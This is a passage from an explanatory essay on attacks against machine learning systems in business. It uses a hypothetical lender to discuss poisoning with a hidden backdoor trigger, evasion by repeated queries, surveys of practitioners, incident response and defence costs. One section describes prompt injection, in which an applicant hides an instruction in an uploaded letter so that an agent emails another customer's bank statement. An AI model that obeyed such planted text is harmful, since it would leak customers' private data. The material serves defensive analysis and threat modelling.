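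The catalogue could have corrected some of the mistakes practitioners made in the interviews. One of its tactics covers the ways an attacker can gain access to a model, and CyberDefenders stresses the difference between querying a public interface and holding the model's parameters. The contractor's engineer, who thought evasion required access to the servers, would have found both kinds of access listed there. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise, and recommends ATLAS as support for threat modelling. The vocabulary has to come with explanations, as the example of the participant who thought of Python modules shows.

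ATLAS also grows quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies such as JPMorganChase, Lloyds and Microsoft helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes a new release every month. A filter lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones, which helps teams with little time. But a technique that is mature because criminals have used it against face recognition may still be irrelevant to a loan broker.

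The case studies can't supply the missing probabilities either. An attack becomes a case study only if somebody notices it and is willing to publish it, and nobody knows how many similar systems went unharmed. If ATLAS contained five cases about chatbots and one about credit scoring, the lender still couldn't conclude that its chatbot was in five times as much danger.

NIST (2025), which published the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, says it is organised by type of machine learning, stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The lender could use the last three as headings for its threat model. Under them, it would have to add that brokers earn a commission on every approved loan, which its sales department already knows but no general catalogue could include.

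OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, ranks risks for applications built on language models. SC Media reports that the 2026 list puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs. OWASP (2026) bases the list on thousands of real incidents and includes attack scenarios, countermeasures and references to ATLAS and NIST. The list is a sensible starting point for the lender's language model.

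The same list could mislead the lender if it treated the ranking as its own list of priorities. The ranking covers language models, so it leaves out the broker's attack, which is to change a loan's purpose to fool the credit model. A company could work through all ten risks and still lose most of its money to that broker. The project's sponsors also include companies that sell security products (OWASP, 2026). That doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it gives a company another reason to ask which of the risks its own attackers could exploit.

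### When the model reads documents and uses tools

Grosse and colleagues defined access by asking who could query a model and who could see its outputs. They did not send their questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The two questions about access are not enough for a language model that reads outside documents, because anyone who can write text that the model reads can influence it, even without an account.

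Suppose the lender lets its language model look up customers' files and email applicants to ask for missing documents. The model is now an agent, a system that takes actions by itself. An applicant who knows nothing about the model uploads a letter with a hidden instruction to attach another customer's bank statement to the next email. He can't see the summary the model writes, so he would fall within the survey's 7.4% of cases in which outsiders can submit inputs but see no outputs. An ordinary evasion attacker in that position can't see whether the attack is working, but this applicant receives the bank statement by email. Limiting him to 100 queries a day, or even two, would make no difference because he needs to send only one document.

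Attacks of this kind have already happened. In a separate list of risks for agents, OWASP (2025) cites EchoLeak as a case where hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data unnoticed. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the risk as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions. Some hidden instructions are likely to succeed, so the lender's threat model should also list what the language model could then do.

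Catalogues are more helpful here than for the credit model. MITRE (2026) examined attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision. Its researchers matched the attacks to techniques in ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the steps that attackers rely on. A company that blocks one of these steps may stop several attackers without knowing which ones it will face.

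The lender would still have to choose between defences, and the choice again depends on the attacker. If it fears the applicant who wants somebody else's bank statement, it should let the model open only the file of the person whose letter it is reading. Restricting emails to the address on file wouldn't help, because that address is the applicant's own. If it fears a fake employer who hides an instruction in a reference letter to get the applicant's records, it should restrict the address. Restricting the files wouldn't help, because the model could still open the applicant's file.

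## Would a company know that its model was under attack?

Even if the lender has written its threat models, tested the credit model and chosen its defences, some attacks will still get through. Whether anyone notices them depends mostly on what the lender was recording at the time.

A lender's security logs already record the time of each request, the account and whether the password was right. That is enough to investigate a stolen password, but not to spot a broker who tries 29 versions of one customer's application in an afternoon. To spot that, the lender has to keep the contents of each application and match them to a customer. It also needs the scores to tell this broker from one who sends several versions to correct typing errors, because a broker who is trying to get an approval stops when the score passes the required 0.7.

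| What the lender records | What it could notice | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each application in full, with account and customer | 29 versions for one customer | A broker who has worked out the parameters and sends only the best version |
| Each score | An applicant with almost no income scoring 0.93 | A score that creeps from 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Each change to the training data, with its source | One broker's customers repaying suspiciously well | False labels spread over many brokers |
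| Each version of the model, with its training data | The month in which the 0.93 first became possible | Anything older than the first saved version |

The saved versions of the model are easy to keep and can narrow the search. If the strange application scores 0.31 on April's model and 0.93 on May's, the data scientist only has to check the records that arrived in between.

The other records are riskier to keep. They contain the incomes and debts of everyone who applied, including people the lender turned down, so they would be valuable to a thief, and privacy law may limit how long the lender can keep them. But the customer whom the backdoor let through in June doesn't stop paying until winter, and if the lender deletes records after 90 days, the application that would explain the loss is gone by then.

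### What an accuracy dashboard can catch

Companies usually monitor a model in production with a dashboard that tracks its accuracy. This catches clumsy poisoning. If a vandal flips a random tenth of the loan labels, a tenth of the labels in the test set are wrong too. Even a model that had learned nothing false would then appear to drop from 96% accuracy to about 87%, and somebody would ask why. But the 300 records behind the broker's backdoor slightly improve the test result.

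A single evasion doesn't show up. Say the model approves 9,000 loans a month and 180 of them (2%) go bad. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 13 in either direction (one standard deviation). If the alarm goes off at three standard deviations, brokers can add 39 bad loans to a typical month without triggering it. The lender also learns of each default only months after the decision.

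Splitting the dashboard by broker makes an attack much easier to notice. A broker with 100 of those loans normally has two bad ones, and seven would trigger the same alarm, though a single bad loan would still look like bad luck. With 90 such brokers, chance would produce four or five false alarms a year, which is tolerable if someone has time to look into them.

None of the 21 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a model for attacks. Several tracked accuracy or ordinary software metrics, and several others did not monitor their models at all. One speech recognition researcher looked into errors when a client reported them. Relying on client reports can work for accidental errors, because a broker will complain if a good customer is refused a loan, but a broker will not report that a bad customer got one.

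The engineer at the data science contractor came closest. The team occasionally compared its current data statistically with data from a month earlier to look for changes. Such a comparison could expose the lender's backdoor, but only if someone thought to count how often rents ended in each number of cents. If every number is equally common, about 2,000 of the 200,000 records should end in 13, and an extra 300 would be almost seven standard deviations too many. Mink and colleagues expect ordinary metrics to reveal some poisoning and some attacks that need many queries, but only after the damage has begun. They expect subtler evasion to go undetected by these metrics.

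### How often attacks happen

Counts of attacks may be unreliable if hardly anyone is looking for them. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, including eight who reported more than four. The researchers then read the comments these respondents had written in the box below the question.

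| What the 24 described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Stolen computing power, a botnet or intercepted traffic | 4 |
| Nothing clear, or nothing | 9 |

The share therefore falls from 17.3% to 3.6%. Two of the three evasion cases concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third involved people spamming a system to improve their job search. One of the two poisoning reports is vague. In the other, which is the most convincing of all the reports, a partner company's staff, who labelled training data and feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the work.

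Leaving out the two doubtful vehicle cases gives 2.2%. Adding all nine unclear answers and the six data breaches gives 14.4%. The researchers assume the breaches had nothing to do with machine learning, but can't be sure. These percentages are the share of people who had ever experienced an attack, not the share of companies attacked in a given year.

Respondents described more cases in their answers to other questions. One had watched users try different comments to learn which ones a spam filter would catch, then share the results. This is evasion, but it appeared in an answer about membership inference. Another described a model that got worse because one family of malware had swamped its training data. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

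The sample could make the figure too high or too low. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members are more likely than most to recognise an attack. Nine people declined because they knew too little, had not been exposed to the topic or found it irrelevant. Another declined for confidentiality reasons and may have had something to report.

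Missed attacks and false reports can also offset each other in a survey. Suppose that attackers target 10% of companies, that only a tenth of the victims notice, and that 3% of the other companies mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. A survey would then find a rate of $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.03$, or 3.7%, almost exactly what Grosse and colleagues found. Nearly three quarters of the reports would be wrong, and the true rate would be almost three times the reported one. These numbers are invented, but the survey doesn't rule them out.

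Later surveys don't necessarily cover the same kind of attack. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* (2026) is about "AI-powered" cyberattacks, meaning attacks made with AI. That includes a phishing email written by a chatbot, even if it harms no model, but excludes the broker's false loan records, because he can mark a loan "repaid" without using AI.

Public collections of cases can't settle the question either. MITRE's ATLAS case studies include both researchers' demonstrations and criminal attacks. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and covers alleged harms involving AI systems, so it includes accidents and deepfake frauds as well as attacks on models. Neither can require companies to report incidents. A bank that lost money to an evasion attack has good reasons to keep quiet, and may have misclassified the loss as bad debt.

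Mink and colleagues name three attacks on deployed models. Attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, so that it flagged harmless ones. Others fooled the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. The third attack targeted Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Mink and colleagues also cite more than a dozen papers in which researchers evaded, poisoned or extracted information from production systems, which proves that such attacks are possible but not that they are common. A low count of incidents is therefore weak evidence for deciding what to spend.

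### Tay

Tay is the best documented of the three. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. People noticed without a monitoring system because Tay's posts were public. Twitter users shared them, and journalists then reported on them.

Peter Lee, who led the company's research division, apologised two days after the launch. He blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was. Some of the worst posts appeared because users told Tay to repeat after them. Many people have since described the case as poisoning, but a chatbot doesn't learn anything from a sentence just by repeating it. The distinction affects the repair, because the company can remove a repeat function in an afternoon but may need a new model if the training data is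 bad.

On 30 March Microsoft switched Tay back on by accident during testing. It misbehaved again, and the company took it down permanently.

Microsoft had some advantages that the lender lacks. It ran the chatbot itself, so it was clear who could stop it, and losing Tay did the company little harm beyond embarrassment. A false approval is also much harder to notice than a racist tweet, because only the broker, who benefits from it, and perhaps a loan officer ever see it.

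### Confirming the attack and stopping the model

In December the lender's collections department passes on an odd case, a customer with almost no income whose application scored 0.93. The model is wrong in about 4% of cases, so this might be an ordinary mistake. The data scientist takes the application from the log and changes one fact at a time. When she changes the rent from 715.13 to 715.14, the score falls to 0.22. One cent of rent shouldn't affect anyone's ability to repay, so she has good reason to suspect a backdoor.

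Next the lender has to limit the damage. Switching the model off is safe, but loan officers would then have to decide every application by hand. Reviewing only the approvals would still mean about 450 a working day. Reviewing only the applications that list a rent ending in 13 cents would mean about five. The lender can do this within the hour if the data scientist has the authority to order it or can reach somebody who does.

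In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals, ISACA (2026) found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. The full results, in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

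The 56% refers to individual respondents, not companies. An auditor may not know how to stop the credit model even though an engineer at the same company could do it in a minute. Of those who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. However, ISACA reports on its blog that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly. At least 20 of the 32 percentage points are therefore estimates not based on such a test.

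ISACA (2026) reports that 59% of its 681 European respondents did not know how long their organisation would take to stop a compromised AI system, and 21% said half an hour or less. ISACA infers that most organisations might leave such a system running for more than half an hour. That's possible, but respondents who didn't know the time may work for organisations that could act faster. The question also covers any AI system, from a little-used office chatbot to a model that approves 9,000 loans a month.

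Few organisations practise responding to AI incidents. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports on another ISACA survey, of more than 1,800 security professionals, in which 64% said their organisation had never run an exercise for an AI incident. Only 8% said their organisation ran them regularly, and 17% said it included AI in broader exercises. 48% said their organisation had no playbook for AI incidents or that they did not know of one. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 71% for organisations without exercises, but that is the European figure.

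The exercises that companies do run may not help with a backdoor. Hinton lists scenarios involving leaks of sensitive data through AI systems, fraud and phishing that use AI, and misuse of generative AI by staff. Only the first could involve an attack on a model. Hinton also points out that insurers ask applicants whether they have tested their incident plans, and that a company can truthfully say yes without having rehearsed an AI incident.

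The results of a survey for Cohesity, which sells data backup and recovery, seem more optimistic. Hinton reports that 39% of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers said their plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems. However, the two surveys asked different people different questions, and covering an attack in a plan is much easier than finding out at short notice who may switch off the credit model.

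### Finding the cause

The data scientist knows the trigger but not who planted it. If the training table had a column for the source of each record, she could list the loans labeled "repaid" with rents ending in 13 cents and see that 300 of them came from one broker. Without that column, somebody has to trace every suspicious record by hand.

Written documentation might tell an investigator where to start, but it is often missing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews research on model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model does and how its makers trained it. In a 2022 study cited there, fewer than half of the models had a card. Makers mostly filled in the sections on training and citation, while under 20% of the cards covered risks and limitations. The documentation standards themselves often leave out security, so even a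 card that follows its template exactly could contain no information about attacks. Appel proposes adding a security section.

In ISACA's poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. Some of the 43% may be overconfident, since few respondents tested their shutdown process.

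### Why a model is hard to patch

The lender has to delete the 300 records and retrain the model to remove the backdoor, because a programmer can't fix it by correcting a line of code. Retraining may change every parameter. If the new model's decisions differ from the old one's on just 1% of applications, retraining alone will cause the lender to reject some honest customers it would have approved last week.

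Going back to an older version is faster, but only helps if the lender has one from before the poisoning. The lender also has to delete the false records, or the next monthly retraining will put the backdoor back.

Then she has to check the repair, which is easy for a known trigger. She changes the rent on 1,000 rejected applications to end in 13 cents and counts how many the new model approves. If she found only 250 of the 300 records, the remaining 50 might still keep the backdoor working, and this test would probably reveal it. But the broker may have planted a second backdoor, and she can't test for that one without knowing its trigger.

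To test a fix for an evasion attack, she can rerun her search through all 504 versions of each application. If the success rate drops from 38% to 4%, the model is clearly better, but a broker with 100 rejected customers still gets about four of them approved. Software engineers can usually say that a bug is gone, whereas the lender can only show that the attacks it thought of succeed less often. Fixing the model also doesn't recover the money it has already lent.

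Rented models are easier to fix in one respect, because the supplier can change a model or the software around it on its own servers and every customer gets the new version at once. Ordinary patches often go uninstalled for months. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in its Copilot assistant this way in 2025, by changing the software on its own servers.

### Numbering and scoring the flaws

EchoLeak also has a number, CVE-2025-32711, in the public register of vulnerabilities. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that machine learning had no equivalent register, but EchoLeak's entry shows that flaws in AI products can be listed in the same one as flaws in web browsers. The register works best when a flaw is in a particular product whose supplier can fix it. The unsafe file loading in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox fits even better, because it is an ordinary bug in a machine learning tool.

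A public number doesn't suit the lender's credit model at all, because nobody else uses the model and only attackers would learn anything from it. A number only partly suits a downloadable model with a backdoor. It can identify the original file, but customers often train such models further and save them under other names. A security team that searches its computers for the original may find nothing, even if the backdoor survived the extra training.

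A different problem with severity scores is that they depend on the analyst's judgment. The widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System bases its scores on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account, how complex the attack is, and how badly it harms secrecy, integrity and availability. Suppose a security analyst applies version 3.1 to the broker's evasion attack. The attack works over the internet, needs an ordinary account and no help from anyone else, and badly damages the integrity of the loan decisions without exposing data or stopping the service. It scores 6.5 out of 10 if the analyst rates its complexity as low, but 5.3 if the analyst rates it as high.

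The form has no field for how often the attack succeeds. If the lender cut the success rate from 38% to 4% by retraining the model, the analyst could fill in the form exactly as before and get 6.5 again.

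## Is the neglect ignorance or a reasonable business choice?

A severity score of 6.5 rates the broker's attack as fairly serious, but it doesn't measure whether stopping it is worth the money. The lender may have left its credit model undefended because nobody there had heard of such attacks, or because the product manager compared the likely losses with the price of a defence and decided to spend the money elsewhere. An outsider couldn't tell which reason was the real one, but a training course would help only with the first. In the second case, the lender already knows about the attacks and might be right to leave the model undefended.

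### What practitioners know

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, ran an online survey of ML practitioners from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed the students. (*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* gives the sample as 72 interviews, which matches neither the survey nor its pilot, in which 41 practitioners and 32 students took part.)

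Participants saw the names of four attacks: poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation (getting a model to take one person for another). Each name came with a short explanation in case participants knew the attack by another name, but 24% had never heard of any of the four. The introduction announced the topic and the researchers did not pay participants, so people who already cared about security were probably more likely to finish. The share who had never heard of any of the attacks may well have been higher among practitioners in general.

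Of the 83 participants, 54 called securing their models important or very important, though some may have said so because they knew what the survey was about. But those who thought it more important knew hardly more about it (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Knowledge was more strongly correlated with years of experience (0.36). Only 25 participants had learned about the subject at university, while 61 had picked it up through practice, where people learn little about attacks that nobody notices.

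The paper's title comes from a comment by a participant who had never thought about security, mainly because the systems were "research oriented rather than production oriented". Another participant had not needed the knowledge because they had not yet worked with sensitive data. Both reasons are sensible, and they show that staying ignorant of security can be a choice.

If practitioners generally learned about attacks when their work called for it, those who handle personal data should know more than the rest. Boenisch and colleagues found no significant difference. They scored awareness from 0 for the least aware participant to 1 for the most aware. People whose data related directly to individuals averaged 0.35, and people whose data had nothing to do with individuals averaged 0.32. Company size made no significant difference either. (Because the scale is relative, it can compare groups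 but can't show that awareness is low overall, although the researchers also use it that way.)

In a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 40 (29%) said they knew about attacks on it. Those 40 were more concerned than the other respondents about each real attack in the questionnaire, and they reported more protective measures. The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. The 40 were not significantly more worried about that one, so their concern about the real attacks was not just general anxiety.

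This may not mean that knowledge leads to action, because people who are already worried may read up on the subject, as Grosse and colleagues point out. The measures also included documentation and incident plans, which a company may have for other reasons. Respondents who expected to become a target, or who had already experienced some kind of attack, also reported more measures, which is what we would expect if companies were weighing up the risk.

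### Reasons for not worrying

About half of the 139 respondents rated an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% rated it as likely or very likely. Many could explain why a particular attack didn't concern them. In 14 of the 51 replies on why poisoning was irrelevant, respondents said outsiders couldn't reach the training data, and in eight they doubted that anyone would bother. One respondent's data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. On model stealing, three respondents said they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be worthless.

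The people who made these arguments had thought about an attacker, though perhaps only when a questionnaire asked them to. Some of their arguments are correct. In the 2023 survey of access described earlier, a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access, which would make most attacks hard for anyone but a client or an employee.

Other arguments rest on a misunderstanding of the attack, which can lead even a company that weighs the risk carefully to the wrong decision. Five replies dismissed evasion because the training data was of good quality or hard to reach, but evasion doesn't involve the training data. Another reply relied on multifactor login, access controls and encryption, none of which would stop the lender's broker, who has an account.

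### How practitioners miss the subject

Mink and colleagues asked their 21 participants how they normally learned new things. Some learned through projects, but these almost never required them to learn about attacks on models. Others learned through company training, which was the only place several participants had encountered security. The courses covered phishing, safe passwords and who may see which data. One data scientist recalled being told not to leave a password on a sticky note. Nobody had learned about attacks on models from a company course, a security certificate or an online course on sites such as Coursera and Udemy.

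The few who had come across the subject at university were all taking master's degrees at the time. Several others knew of it only from podcasts, Reddit, Twitter or the blogging site Medium, and the manager in banking said the podcasts had covered the hackers' side in more detail than the models. A speech recognition researcher thought so much was happening in the field that what one came across was partly a matter of chance.

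Some participants became interested as soon as the interviewers explained the attacks, and one planned to look for a course. This supports the ignorance explanation, although it is easy to express interest to a researcher who has just spent an hour asking about the topic.

The 2026 study *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* tested the effect of people's backgrounds more formally. It surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning, recruited through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni message board. One of its five hypotheses concerned capture-the-flag games, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

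| Hypothesis | Result among the 12 professionals |
|---|---|
| A background in security, privacy or machine learning influences concern about attacks on models | Supported for security and for education in privacy, but not for machine learning |
| Professionals use capture-the-flag games to learn about these attacks | Not supported; nobody mentioned the games |
| Companies' current policies guard properly against these attacks | Not supported |
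| Non-technical factors such as ethics, money and convenience matter for adopting defences | Consistent with the answers; ethics came first and money last |
| Technical factors such as accuracy and speed matter for adopting defences | Consistent with the answers; accuracy came first |

The result on backgrounds is the most useful if it holds up, because it would mean that knowing how to build models doesn't make people worry about attacks on them. But a sample of 12 people can't establish much. The researchers ran six tests for this hypothesis, which at the usual 5% level gives roughly a one in four chance of at least one false positive. Under a stricter threshold that corrects for this (0.05 divided by six, or about 0.008), only education in privacy remains significant (p = 0.001). Nor does the lack of a significant result for a machine learning background prove that it has no effect, since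 a test on 12 people misses most effects.

In the second part of the study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University played two capture-the-flag games that the researchers wrote. In the harder one, they fed a bakery's chatbot false training sentences until it misidentified the best-selling cookie. Before the study, nine students had learned about website attacks from such games, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. After playing, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated.

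The researchers hypothesized that students' education and earlier experience with such games would each go along with a preference for learning this way. Fourteen of the 15 students had played before, so the comparison on experience depends on a single student. The results suggest that half an hour of practice can change people's opinions, at least among enthusiasts and in the short term. The researchers did not follow the students into jobs to see whether they defended machine learning systems there.

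### The gap on the security side

Security staff might have the same gap in their knowledge, or the opposite one. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants worked in security operations centres, the units that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The interviews were mainly about how participants use language models in their own work, such as writing incident reports, so the interviews provide little evidence about who protects a company's credit model.

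Many participants admitted that they did not understand what language models can do. One security engineer used them daily without being sure what they did in the background. But the participants did know about the attacks. They kept raising prompt injection and poisoning, even though the researchers had deliberately left both off their list of risks. One participant said that no reliable defence against prompt injection existed. Another, from a red team, had found a misconfigured assistant that gave access to every employee's salary.

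These security staff knew roughly what the data scientists in Mink and colleagues' study didn't, but they lacked some of the data scientists' own knowledge. The difference may be partly due to the years between the studies, since prompt injection has had far more publicity than poisoned loan records. Thurner and colleagues also accepted only people with experience of language models.

Ignorance is a weaker explanation for how the security staff acted on their knowledge. Many wanted to adopt language models despite their concerns, because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice. They also recommended safeguards that they didn't have. Almost all of them suggested connecting a model to the organisation's own documents so that it would make up less, but only one reported doing so. Participants also suggested training models for their own needs, but conceded that they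 lacked the data, resources or expertise. These safeguards are mainly against errors, not attackers, but the answers show that people can know about a remedy without applying it.

### Time, money and accuracy

Participants in Mink and colleagues' 2023 interviews expected similar obstacles. The logistics engineer said projects were so short that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". A software engineer expected to need extra time just to understand the subject. The participant from military intelligence thought an adequate defence would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

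The logistics engineer thought customers would accept a less accurate model if an attack could otherwise ruin the whole project. But the analyst in government finance thought a bank would not, because every loss of accuracy costs it money, and concluded that the security staff should adapt rather than the model builders.

These answers are better evidence of what would happen if the companies learned about the attacks than of why they had no defences. The interviewers asked about obstacles after explaining the attacks, which nearly half of the participants had not known about before. A company can't have rejected adversarial training as too expensive if nobody there had heard of it.

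The analyst's answer also suggests that what is reasonable for an employee may not be reasonable for the company. If the lender's data scientist adds a defence that lowers accuracy from 96% to 95.9%, her manager will see the drop in the next report, but nobody will see the fraud the defence prevented. So it may be sensible for her to leave the model alone even when the lender would gain from the defence, and training her would not change that.

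### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

The best-known argument that companies are right to ignore much of the research comes from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from both companies and universities. A gradient shows how much a model's output would change if an attacker slightly changed each part of the input. Many attacks in the research literature use it to find the most effective change, which normally requires the model's parameters. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify a real attacker who worked this way.

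The neglect could be a reasonable choice for economic reasons. Appel summarises the team's view that a security measure should add as much as possible to the attacker's expense and effort while adding as little as possible to the defender's. Attackers make a similar calculation, and have no reason to spend a week on mathematics if a crude trick works within hours.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to models that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a model's parameters and usually can't query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based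 attacks are demanding and bring little benefit in this field, but that conclusion favours the less demanding method the paper itself promotes.

The argument is sound, but it covers only one way of attacking. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best, following much the same strategy as the gradient-based attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. The lender's broker searched without a gradient, changing one field at a time, and would have got 240 of 1,000 rejected applications approved.

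For a simple model, the gradient isn't difficult anyway. In the lender's logistic regression, the effect of the $k$-th fact on the score $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_k}=p(1-p)\,w_k$$

so a broker who has worked out the parameters from 21 applications has the gradient as well. Since he would submit only one ordinary-looking form, anyone who later searched for attackers who compute gradients would not find him.

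If real attackers prefer cheap methods, the lender should start with cheap defences. It would be a mistake to conclude that it needs none.

### When a defence pays

Let $p_0$ be the probability of a successful attack in a year without the defence and $p_1$ the probability with it. $L$ is the loss from a successful attack, $C$ the yearly cost of the defence and $A$ the yearly value of the accuracy that the model loses. The defence pays if

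$$(p_0-p_1)\,L > C + A$$

Say a group of brokers could get 200 bad loans approved in a year, each costing the lender 5,000 euros, so $L$ is 1 million euros. The roughly 17 extra bad loans a month would not set off the alarm on the lender's dashboard, which needs about 39. The lender puts the probability of such an attack at 10% a year.

The lender first considers adversarial training, which would reduce the probability to 4%. Staff and computing would cost 60,000 euros a year. Accuracy would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, adding 120 mistakes across 120,000 applications. If 100 of these are good customers worth 400 euros each and 20 are bad loans that lose 5,000 euros each, the lost accuracy costs 140,000 euros. The lender should not use adversarial training, because it would pay 200,000 euros in total to save $0.06 \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or 60,000.

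The lender then considers sending the fourth version of any customer's application to a loan officer. The model stays the same, so $A$ is zero. The officers' time and the loss of a few impatient customers would cost 20,000 euros a year. If this halves the probability to 5%, the lender saves 50,000 euros, for a net gain of 30,000.

Both results depend on the 10% figure, which the lender made up. The next table assumes that adversarial training always prevents 60% of successful attacks and the loan officers prevent 50%.

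| Yearly probability of a successful attack | Saving from adversarial training (cost: €200,000) | Saving from the loan officers' check (cost: €20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €6,000 | €5,000 |
| 4% | €24,000 | €20,000 |
| 10% | €60,000 | €50,000 |
| 40% | €240,000 | €200,000 |

On its own, the check breaks even at a probability of 4% and adversarial training at about 33%, so neither is worth having at 1% and each is at 40%. The lender also can't add the savings together, because once the loan officers have brought the probability down from 10% to 5%, adversarial training prevents 60% of a smaller risk and saves only 30,000 euros.

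The lender only needs to know whether the yearly probability of an attack is above or below 4%, but its own experience is not enough to establish that. If it has seen no attack in five years, the true probability could still be as high as 45% a year, by the same 95% standard as in the section on testing. It would need 74 years without an attack to be confident that the probability was below 4%, and it would have to be sure it had noticed every attack. Seventy-four similar lenders could gather the same evidence in one year if they shared their records. Existing surveys can't replace these records, because they count people who have ever noticed an attack.

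Companies could argue that an unknown probability is a reason not to spend money, since they can't pay for protection against every danger that somebody can describe but nobody can measure. This argument is stronger against a defence that costs 200,000 euros than against one that costs 20,000, and it is weakest against finding out what the threats are. If two days of writing a threat model cost the lender 2,000 euros, the exercise pays for itself within a year even if only one in 15 such exercises turns up a measure as good as the loan officers' check. For a model that sorts the post, it may be reasonable not to look for threats at all.

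### Losses that somebody else bears

The lender's calculation includes only its own money. Suppose a broker poisons the training data so that the model turns away a rival's customers, and 500 honest people have to borrow elsewhere. The lender loses 400 euros of profit on each, or 200,000 euros in total. The customers each pay 1,600 euros more in interest, or 800,000 euros in total.

A defence that costs 50,000 euros a year and lowers the probability of this attack by ten percentage points would save the lender 20,000 euros, so the lender declines it. If the customers' losses were included, the defence would save 100,000 euros, twice its cost. The lender can make this choice without anyone there being ignorant or careless. The hospital is in a similar position. If membership inference reveals the disease of patients in a training set, the patients suffer most, and the hospital suffers only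 if they find out and complain, or if somebody makes it pay.

Even if every company's neglect were a well-informed choice, that would show only that the choice was good for the companies.

### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

A company that has deliberately accepted a risk should be able to say who decided, when, and roughly what figures they used. Interviewers could ask to see a record of the decision. Even if a data scientist has never heard of the attacks, someone above her may have considered them, and only a record would show that.

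Companies weighing costs would probably skip adversarial training but often adopt cheap defences like the loan officers' check, while companies unaware of the attacks would probably skip both. Only one of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants had implemented any defence against attacks on models. In the earlier study by Bieringer and colleagues, eight of 15 had something that made attacks harder, but often for unrelated reasons. Both results fit ignorance better than a business choice, although practitioners may not know about a query limit that another team has set.

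Membership inference should worry healthcare companies in particular, but the 18 healthcare respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey were not significantly more concerned about it than everyone else. This again suggests that people aren't matching their concern to the stakes, though the researchers warn that the group may have been too small to show a difference. Respondents from IT security companies were more concerned about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. They probably know more about attacks and also face more attackers, so their greater concern could reflect either knowledge or risk.

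On the evidence so far, ignorance seems to be the main reason many companies have never weighed the risk of an attack against the cost of defences, though some would still do little after weighing it because of the cost. To test this, researchers could recruit companies that have models in use, pick half of them at random, attack their models with permission, and give them the results along with a list of defences and prices. A year later, the researchers would count the defences in both groups. The companies that received the results should have more defences if ignorance was the obstacle, but about the same number if companies had already weighed the risk properly.

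Such an experiment would need about 140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the information raised the share of companies with a defence from 5% to 15%. Each group would be five times as large as the entire sample that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed.

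## Does appointing a red team solve the problem?

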